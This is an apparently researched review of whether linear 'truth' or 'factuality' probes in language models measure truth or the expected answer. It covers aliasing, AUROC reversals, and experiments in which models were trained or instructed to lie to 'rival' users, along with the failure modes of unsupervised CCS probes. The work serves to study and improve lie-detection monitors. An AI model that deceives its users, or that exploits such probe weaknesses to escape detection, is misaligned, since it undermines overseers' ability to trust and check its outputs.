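# Construct validity of linear probe directions: does a "factuality" direction measure truth or the model's behaviour?

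## What a linear probe measures and what its label claims

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activity of a trained neural network to test whether that activity carries information about a property of the input. In a language model, the property might be whether a sentence is true or a request is harmful. Fitting the probe yields a direction in the space of the model's internal states, which researchers usually name after the property they were looking for, such as a "truth direction", a "factuality direction" or an "ethics direction". Probes take little compute to run alongside a model, and several groups have proposed them as lie detectors because they do not rely on what the model writes.

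A probe direction is named after the labels researchers put on their examples, and those labels may fit more than one property. In ordinary data, the true answer is also the answer the user asked for, the one the model is most likely to give, and the one it would confirm if asked again. A direction that separates true from false answers in such data could track any of these properties. Whether it tracks the one it is named for is a question of construct validity. This term from psychological testing refers to how well the evidence supports interpreting a measurement as the concept it is named for rather than as something else.

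### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A sentence of twenty tokens produces 640 activations in either model, and a researcher could fit a probe to any of them. Most work on truth probes uses activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to.

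Researchers therefore have to choose a layer and a token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose theirs by experiment. They ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Then they copied single activations from the true run into the false one and recorded how far the model's answer shifted towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city name, at the position where the model gives its answer, and at the end of the statement, including its full stop. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, they chose layer 15 at the full stop.

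Researchers who probe questions and answers must also choose the token at which to take the activation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, write "Yes" or "No" into the transcript themselves and take the activation at that token, which lets them score answers the model would never have given. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, takes it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model generates its answer.

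### How the direction is fitted

Write x for an activation and y for its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe gives each activation the score

s(x) = θ·x + b

where θ is the direction, b is a constant and θ·x is the projection of the activation onto θ (up to the length of θ). Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))), and picks the θ and b that minimise

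−(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ] + λ‖θ‖²

over the n fitting examples. The bracket punishes confident mistakes. The last term keeps θ small, which matters because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples a great many directions can separate the fitting data perfectly.

The other common recipe needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of the true examples, μ⁺, and that of the false examples, μ⁻, and subtracts:

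θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even on clean data, as Marks and Tegmark point out. Suppose activations have two coordinates, truth affects only the first, and the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Suppose also that another feature spreads the activations within each class, with variance 1 on both coordinates and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The difference of means is (2, 0), which lies along the truth axis. Given plenty of normally distributed data, logistic regression converges to a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away, because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. In general, it approaches the direction of C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where C is the covariance within the classes. The direction that classifies best in this example is therefore not the best estimate of the direction along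 which the model represents truth.

Both formulas depend on truth only through y. If another property takes the same values as y on every fitting example, both formulas return the same θ regardless of which property the researcher meant to measure. This problem is known as aliasing.

### How to read an AUROC

Researchers usually summarize a probe's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting one half. Suppose three true answers score 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and three false answers score 0.9, −0.5 and −1.2. The true answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

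An AUROC of 1 means that every true answer scores higher than every false one, and 0.5 is chance level. A score with an AUROC well below 0.5 still separates true answers from false ones, but in reverse order, because flipping the sign of a score with AUROC a gives a score with AUROC 1 − a. Jayabahu trained a model to answer falsely in certain contexts and tested a probe there that had been fitted on truthful contexts. The probe's AUROC was 0.006, which becomes 0.994 when the sign is flipped. Such a result raises the question of why the order reversed.

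*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes the customary statistic in research on "evaluation awareness" (whether a model registers that someone is testing it) as the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. This statistic hides reversals, because a probe that ranks every example backwards gets the same maximum score as one that ranks every example correctly. The AUROC also stays the same when all scores shift by the same amount, so a probe can rank perfectly in a new setting while the threshold chosen in the old one puts every example in the same class.

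### Where "truth directions" came from

Linear probes began in image recognition, where Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the activations of two vision networks to predict what was in the picture, according to the history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to truthfulness in language models. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Prompting one of the models directly, with a few labelled examples, averaged about 54%. Azaria and Mitchell took the result as evidence of what the model "believes". Later accounts have tended to omit that their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not define a single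 direction, and that the sentences came from reference tables and ChatGPT, not from a model that was lying.

Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that these classifiers failed on sentences containing the word "not", and Marks and Tegmark took the failure as a sign that the classifiers might have found something that only correlates with truth. To improve on this work, Marks and Tegmark used short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, along with negated and combined versions. In the abstract of the fuller version of *The Geometry of Truth*, they claim that "at sufficient scale" language models linearly represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements. An earlier abstract made the claim without that qualification.

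Marks and Tegmark had good evidence that their probes respond to truth. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes fitted only on comparisons of numbers reached over 95% accuracy on statements about Spanish translations. They also tested the most obvious alternative, that the probes respond to how probable the text is. Truth correlated with the probability the largest model assigned to the text at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Probes fitted to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance on data where truth and probability conflicted. Text probability alone therefore does not explain the truth probes' results.

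Marks and Tegmark, however, explicitly limited their claim to the truth value of plain declarative sentences. They excluded correct answers to questions, deception, and compliance (for example, a model that places Paris in Egypt because it was told to answer incorrectly). They also conceded that their data could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". Much of the later work on lie detection applies the word "truth" to the cases they excluded.

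In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied how such directions could arise. They trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model learned to separate the two linearly because identifying the kind of text helped it predict what came next. If large models learn truth this way, the resulting direction might respond to the kind of text as well as to whether a statement is true, but that is an inference from a toy model.

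### What psychologists meant by construct validity

Psychologists had met the same difficulty with personality tests, because they cannot check an anxiety score against a direct measurement of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) ask, "What constructs account for variance in test performance?" Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety has to be compared with other explanations. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, in which case a threat to the student's finances should give a different result. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an established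 anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The lack of correlation with class and aims supports the anxiety interpretation as much as the other correlations do, because a test of ambition would be expected to correlate with both.

Unlike an anxiety test, a truth probe can be checked against a criterion on factual questions, since anyone can look up whether sound travels through a vacuum. Cronbach and Meehl would have called a high AUROC against that criterion concurrent validity, and it may be enough for a user who only needs to sort answers of the same kind. Construct validity matters when a researcher claims that the model represents truth along this direction, or relies on the score in a setting unlike the fitting data.

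Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the general advice into a procedure. They argued that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should not agree too well (discriminant validity). Their standard example of failure was a test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the subtest of general mental alertness that used the same kind of task. The data therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait.

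A probe's "method" is everything about the fitting data other than the concept, including the wording of the prompt, the yes/no format, the chat template and the token position. Testing convergent validity means checking whether directions fitted in different formats agree, and whether each works on the other's data. Noël found that directions for evaluation awareness agreed poorly across wordings. Noël paired six wordings that announce a test with six that suggest ordinary use, kept the task text identical, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. Directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on different halves of the items, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

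Truth probes have done better in some comparisons. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe fitted on raw text still ranked true statements above false ones inside a chat template, with scores of 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking the model to judge correctness changed the fitted direction and weakened transfer from probes fitted without the request. A probe that transfers across one change of format may therefore not transfer as well across another.

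A test of discriminant validity changes only a rival property and checks whether the score stays the same. Marks and Tegmark's check on text probability is of this kind. Cronbach and Meehl described another that applies to language models with little change. People answer the same questionnaire twice, first under instructions to tell the truth and then under instructions to make themselves look good to an employer. If the scores differ widely, there are limits on how far they reflect a lasting trait.

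They also held that a concept gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things, which they called a nomological network. This network is only sketchy for anxiety, but logic supplies a good part of it for truth. Adding "not" to a true sentence should reverse its score, and a sentence joining two claims with "and" should score as true only if both are. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, so the first can't be called a truth direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions aligned.

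Interpretability researchers have only recently begun to use this framework. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) used reliability and construct validity to assess the metrics for grading such explanations. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to a direction itself, which separates good from bad outcomes in a maze game, and also asked whether the model's choices depend on that direction.

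### Three claims in one label

A phrase such as "the model's factuality direction" can make three claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The true/false label is **decodable** if someone with the right direction can recover it from the activations. A high AUROC on held-out examples supports this, provided that a meaningless direction scores clearly lower. In Noël's study, directions built to carry no information about evaluation still recovered a substantial part of each published score, because the test examples also differed in surface form.

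The **identity claim** is that the direction represents factuality rather than something that correlated with it in the data. Evidence for this has to come from conflict cases, where factuality and a named alternative give different labels. Adding more examples where the two agree cannot help. A title like *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) is phrased as an identity claim.

**Use** means that the model uses the direction when it produces an answer. Showing this requires intervening on the activations, and even then the results need careful interpretation. In the maze game, adding the direction changed the model's moves, but removing it left the ordinary effect of good or bad news almost intact.

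Decodability alone might be enough for a monitor if factuality and the other properties the probe could be tracking stay correlated in deployment, but it is not enough for a lie detector, because lying breaks that correlation.

### One answer under two instructions

Lampinen and colleagues' basic science questions include "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", to which the correct answer is "No". Suppose a researcher writes "No" into the transcript as the model's reply, once under a default prompt and once after an instruction to answer every question falsely, and records the activation at that token each time. The researcher could then give the same word any of five labels.

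| Prompt | Ground truth of "No" | Prescribed answer | Likely emitted answer | Likelihood of "No" | Compliance of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | True | "No" | "No" | High | Complies |
| Instruction to answer falsely | True | "Yes" | "Yes" | Low | Violates |

The prescribed answer is the one the prompt calls for. The emitted answer is the one the model would give on its own, assuming here that it knows the fact and follows the instruction. Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to "No" at that point.

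Under the default prompt, every column favours the reply "No", and every column would be reversed for the reply "Yes". A researcher who fits a probe on a thousand such questions could label the examples by any of the five columns and get the same direction. Under the instruction to answer falsely, the ground-truth column stays the same and the other four reverse. On a balanced set of such questions, with both replies scored, a probe that follows ground truth perfectly keeps an AUROC of 1, while a probe that follows any of the other four perfectly falls to 0.

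A score that fell to 0 would count heavily against the label "factuality", but it would not show which of the other four labels should replace it, because those four still agree with one another. Other cases are needed to separate them. For example, if the model ignores the instruction and says "No" anyway, the prescribed answer differs from the one the model gives. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use a formatting rule to set compliance against truth without asking for a falsehood. The model must put its sum in square brackets, and the correct total appears in round brackets.

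A score that stayed at 1 would be consistent with either ground truth or the model's default belief, meaning what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to say otherwise, because both give the answer "No" to this question. Separating the two requires questions that the model ordinarily gets wrong. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately remove such questions from their persona data because they want to test for knowledge that the model demonstrably has.

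## Why the fitting examples cannot tell truth from the expected answer

A yes/no question has a true answer t and a prescribed answer a, each coded +1 for yes and −1 for no. The two are equal when the model is supposed to answer truthfully. If that holds for every fitting example, the labels are aliased, so a "truth probe" fitted to t and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted to a are the same probe.

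A held-out test set from the same source cannot show whether the score measures truth (t) or the expected answer (a), because the two agree there too. The score's meaning remains ambiguous even if the fit has a single best solution. This ambiguity does not imply that the model has a separate direction for each property.

### A two-coordinate example

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows what can go wrong. Let truth set the first coordinate and the prescribed answer the second:

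x = (αt, βa)

Here α and β are positive numbers that give the strength of each property in the activation. On the fitting data a = t, so every "yes" example sits at (α, β) and every "no" example at (−α, −β). The difference of means is (2α, 2β), which gives a direction w proportional to (α, β). Penalised logistic regression gives the same direction, because all the fitting activations lie on one line. The score of a new activation is

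w·x = α²t + β²a

When the prescribed answer is true, a = t, so the score equals (α² + β²)t and the probe is always right. When the prescribed answer is false, a = −t and the score equals (α² − β²)t, so the probe is right only if truth is the stronger property (α² > β²).

| α | β | Score when a = t | Score when a = −t | AUROC for truth when a = −t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5t | −3t | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5t | 3t | 1 |
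| 1 | 1 | 2t | 0 | 0.5 |

With α = 1 and β = 2, the probe ranks every conflict case backwards. The first coordinate still contains the truth, and a probe with direction (1, 0) would recover it without error. A reversed score is therefore not enough to show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Swapping the two strengths makes the probe right on every conflict case without changing its scores on ordinary examples.

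Noise produces values in between. If each coordinate also has independent normal noise with variance 1, then α = 1 and β = 1.2 give an AUROC of about 0.99 on ordinary examples and about 0.35 on conflict cases. Some published deception probes have scored close to the second value. Jayabahu cites an average of 0.376 that Taufeeque and colleagues measured across four models after reinforcement learning, and a value of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues measured under prompted deception. Jayabahu claims only that scores below chance leave aliasing open as a possible cause.

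In the toy model, the remedy is to add an equal number of examples with a = −t and label every example by truth. The prescribed answer then averages to zero within each class, so the class means are (α, 0) and (−α, 0), and their difference lies along the truth axis for any α and β.

### The secret-bit game

Jayabahu designed a game to test this on real models. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns a letter to each value, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with a single letter. The letters and their order change on every trial, so the letter the model is about to write carries almost no information about the bit.

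In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The reward was +1 for a truthful answer to an ally and −1 for a false one. With a rival, it was +1.5 for a false answer and −2 for a truthful one. In the evaluation after training, the model gave false answers on every rival trial and truthful answers on at least 99.8% of ally trials.

For each layer, Jayabahu fitted one logistic-regression probe on ally trials only and another on both ally and rival trials, labelling every trial by the true bit. The final-layer probe fitted only on ally trials had the AUROC of 0.006 mentioned earlier on held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

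An exact identity links the two names for the ally-fitted probe. On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, and reversing the labels has the same effect on an AUROC as flipping the sign of the score. Hence

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

so a truth probe that scores close to 0 is also a nearly perfect prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu confirmed the identity in 751 combinations of model and layer, to within the rounding error of the computer. This only checks the code, since the identity follows from the labels.

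The contrast between the two ways of fitting also appeared in several other models, some of which Jayabahu had only instructed to deceive. The AUROCs below are for the true bit at the final layer on rival trials.

| Model | Source of the deception | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
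| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | Reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Jayabahu also followed three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B across checkpoints. The ally-fitted probe at the final layer kept an AUROC of 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals on at least 90% of trials, then fell below 0.1. In the middle layers, the bit remained recoverable at 0.86 or better throughout. Someone who looked only at the final layer could have concluded that the model stopped representing the truth when it began to lie reliably.

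### What the mixed-fitted probe must be reading

A mixed-fitted probe cannot recover the truth from the prescribed answer a and the user's role r alone. If r is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, the true bit is the product of a and r, an exclusive-or, and no linear score c₁a + c₂r + b has the right sign in all four cases. The two cases with a = r should score positive, and their scores add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The two cases with a = −r should score negative, but their scores also add up to 2b, so b would have to be negative too. If a linear probe fits truth in both roles, the activations must therefore contain something more than a and r.

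The mixed-fitted probe is also not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, which would misjudge every ally trial. At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.59, whereas a reversed direction would give −1. But Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fitted probes' scores on held-out ally trials, so the published figures show success only on rival trials.

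The mixed-fitted probe had about 700 fitting examples and the ally-fitted one about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the bit is linearly recoverable, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels rather than from the extra examples. The remedy also needs labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which the developer of a monitor may not have.

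The most serious limit is that the prompt states the bit that the probe recovers, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input that the model has carried forward rather than a belief about the world. Adding the mixed-fitted direction to this Gemma model's activations also barely changed its answers.

### A bit the model has to work out

To address the copying problem, Jayabahu wrote prompts that do not state the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use the rule "more than", so the model needs both the quantities and the rule to get the bit right.

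In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4, so the delay is evidence that the mixed-fitted probe was not copying a token from the prompt. Jayabahu also checked whether the probe might be doing the comparison itself. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes recovered which quantity was larger and which rule applied, both with an AUROC of 1.000. The probe for the bit remained near chance at those layers, so having both pieces of information available was not enough for it to recover the bit.

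The ally-fitted probe fell below chance here too, to 0.374 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B, both at layer 40. But these models played the game badly. Gemma lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and gave the right answer on only 73.3% of ally trials. Three attempts to teach the task by reinforcement learning failed. The most striking contrast, 0.006 against 1.000, therefore comes from prompts that state the bit.

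The queue prompts also provided an example of aliasing unrelated to deception. Jayabahu fitted a probe using only prompts with the "more than" rule. On these, the bit is 1 exactly when the first quantity is larger, so the fitting data cannot separate the bit from the order of the quantities. On prompts with the opposite rule, the probe's AUROC was 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, as a probe for the order of the quantities would score, but 0.939 at layer 28. The same fitting labels produced a probe for the wrong property at layers 16 and 20 and a fairly good probe for the bit at layer 28. A truth probe fitted only on affirmative statements can go wrong in a similar way on negated ones.

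### Aliased probes that still track truth

When truth and the expected answer agree in all the fitting examples, those examples can't show which one a probe measures, but the probe may still measure truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found many probes that did. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the arithmetic task, for example, when the prompt named Bob, a model would accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output agreed, and noted that the probes might be tracking either one.

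They then tested the probes in Bob's contexts. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth. In later layers the results were less predictable. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes show a similar pattern. In every model where they reversed at the final layer, they had ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer. In the toy model, this would mean that truth is the stronger coordinate in the middle layers and the answer is the stronger one near the output, but this is an interpretation, since neither study measured α and β.

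Two of the reward-trained models in the table did not reverse even at the final layer. Each told allies the truth but gave every rival the same bit regardless of the truth, so about half of its answers to rivals were false. This looks like partial deception because the random letter codes turned the constant bit into a varying letter.

An aliased probe that tracked only the prescribed answer would have scored 0 on these two models, because the prescribed answer to a rival is still the opposite of the true bit. The observed scores of 0.815 and 0.969 rule that out. The results fit better if the second coordinate of the toy model holds the emitted answer. When the answer to rivals is constant, this coordinate would shift every probe score by the same amount, so the ranking would depend only on truth.

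The results for the instructed Gemma-2-9B model complicate this explanation. The model lied on 79.7% of rival trials, so a probe that returned only its final choice would have an AUROC of about 0.2, but the ally-fitted probe scored 0.015. A probe could score that low if it tracked how strongly the model leaned towards each answer, or if it tracked the prescribed answer. Telling these apart requires comparing the probe's scores with both the model's answer and the prescribed answer on trials where the two differ. Jayabahu does not report that comparison.

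Neither a model's rate of lying nor its confidence in its answers was enough to predict which probes would reverse. A Mistral-7B model under instruction lied to every rival, yet its ally-fitted probe still had an AUROC of 0.970, although the model also played poorly and told allies the truth only 53% of the time. Among models that were truthful to at least 98% of allies and lied to at least 99% of rivals, every ally-fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.056 or less at the final layer.

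### Partial aliasing

Candidate labels can also agree on most examples without agreeing on all of them. A common way to build a deception probe is to give a model an honest and a deceptive instruction for the same questions and to label each example by its instruction. The researcher wants to detect lying, so what matters is how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied". With equal numbers of both instructions, Jayabahu shows that the rate of agreement is

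γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of the relevant trials under the honest instruction and on 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives γ = 0.785. The remaining 21.5% of trials are conflict cases. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions perfectly, so γ was 1 and there were no conflict cases at all. A more obedient model is thus a worse source of evidence about what such a probe detects.

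### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts, models or stages of training often fit a new probe in each condition, so a change in the scores can come from the model's activations or from the new fit. Aliasing makes this problem worse, because ordinary validation data cannot show that two probes measure different things. In the toy model with α = β = 1, the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) both score 3t on ordinary examples, but on conflict cases (2, 1) scores t and (1, 2) scores −t.

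Jayabahu found such a pair in Llama-3.1-8B. Jayabahu kept the model's weights fixed and varied the system prompt across 15 instructions to deceive rivals, ranging from a mild hint to an order without exceptions. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference prompt, froze it and applied it to the other 14. Its AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes refitted on ally trials under each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, that range would suggest that some prompts had reversed the representation of truth.

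The gap was largest for one prompt. Under that prompt, the frozen and refitted probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but when tested on the same rival trials, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. The model's behaviour does not explain such low scores, because a refitted probe scored 0.998 under another prompt with almost the same rate of lying (80.3% against 80.5%).

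A frozen probe may not suit the new condition. Jayabahu took mixed-fitted directions from prompts that state the bit and applied them to prompts where the model has to work it out. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The direction that had looked like a perfect truth probe in one task was therefore not a general one. Jayabahu recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores side by side, which at least shows when a conclusion depends on the choice of probe.

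### Searching for truth without labels

If the labels cause the ambiguity, one solution might be to fit the probe without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) avoids labels for a related reason, which is that human labels contain errors and people may be unable to label very hard questions. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on a logical constraint instead. "Yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question, so a probe for truth should give the two answers probabilities that add up to one.

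CCS starts from contrast pairs. For each question, the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records an activation for each. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and likewise for "No", removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. CCS picks the θ and b that minimise

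(1/n) Σᵢ [ (pᵢ⁺ − (1 − pᵢ⁻))² + min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)² ]

The squared difference is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The minimum is the confidence term, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. A pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01. A pair with 0.5 and 0.5 is also consistent, but its loss is 0 + 0.25. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.8 to "No", the loss is 0.49 + 0.64.

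Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and calibrating their answers, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe did not follow the model's output when the two conflicted, but this conflict occurred in only one model.

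The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever sign scored better, which requires labels. Choosing the sign this way on conflict cases would completely hide a reversal. Mallen and colleagues point out that choosing the sign with labels also lets some directions with random weights score well.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

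Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to have the consistency that truth has. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no property of the questions can have it. Let h be such a property, equal to 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. It could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Define a probe by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then

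(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

and the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The total loss is zero, which is the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to every question is h.

A second theorem shows that any fitted probe can be turned into any other classifier without changing the loss. To do this, one replaces p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on only the questions where the two give different answers. This changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, but the consistency term squares that quantity and so stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same, provided that it treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which Farquhar and colleagues arranged with a small correction.

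The proofs show that such probes exist as functions, but not that a linear probe can express them for a given model or that the fitting procedure will find them. The toy model makes both plausible for a probe that tracks the prescribed answer. If "Yes" is the prescribed answer, "No" is not, so the prescribed answer reverses within each pair just as truth does. On ordinary data, the differences between paired activations all lie along (α, β), the same direction the labelled fit produced.

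Adding conflict cases repaired the labelled method, but it does not repair an unlabelled one in the same way. If the toy model contains equal numbers of ordinary and conflict cases, the paired differences vary most along the axis of the stronger property, which is the prescribed answer when α = 1 and β = 2. Mallen and colleagues found a similar result with CCS. When they fitted it on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 54% of the gap between following Bob's errors and following the truth. When they fitted it on Alice's and Bob's questions together, it recovered 15%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, with labels from Alice's easy questions, recovered 75%.

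### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what CCS finds in practice. They compared it with two simpler methods that also use contrast pairs but ignore logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction in which the paired differences vary most, and k-means divides the differences into two clusters. Most of the results below come from Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model.

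In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. All three methods classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the random words. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS did so perfectly from many random starting points but not from others. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so the word alone would cancel out. The activations must therefore have contained some combination of the word and the answer.

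Real datasets do not contain such words, but they do contain opinions. In a second experiment, each prompt said, at random, that Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, and became clear only when Farquhar and colleagues repeated the opinion five times. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer.

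Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that the probes may not have found Alice's beliefs, because they might only register whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's remark. A third experiment avoids the matching words. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct one. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, so two researchers could run the same method on the same data and obtain probes for different things.

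The wording of the prompt mattered even without an inserted distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unsupervised methods did better when the prompt said to take questions literally. Finding out which wording works best requires labels, which these methods were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Later work on unsupervised probes

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama 2 and five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy was still 81% to 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. They found that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, and explains why Farquhar and colleagues saw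 CCS and PCA agree so often.

Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with an eigenvalue calculation that returns a ranked list of directions instead of a single one. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single property. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. The list helps a researcher notice that the pairs differ in more than one way, but the researcher still has to look at examples to decide what each direction represents.

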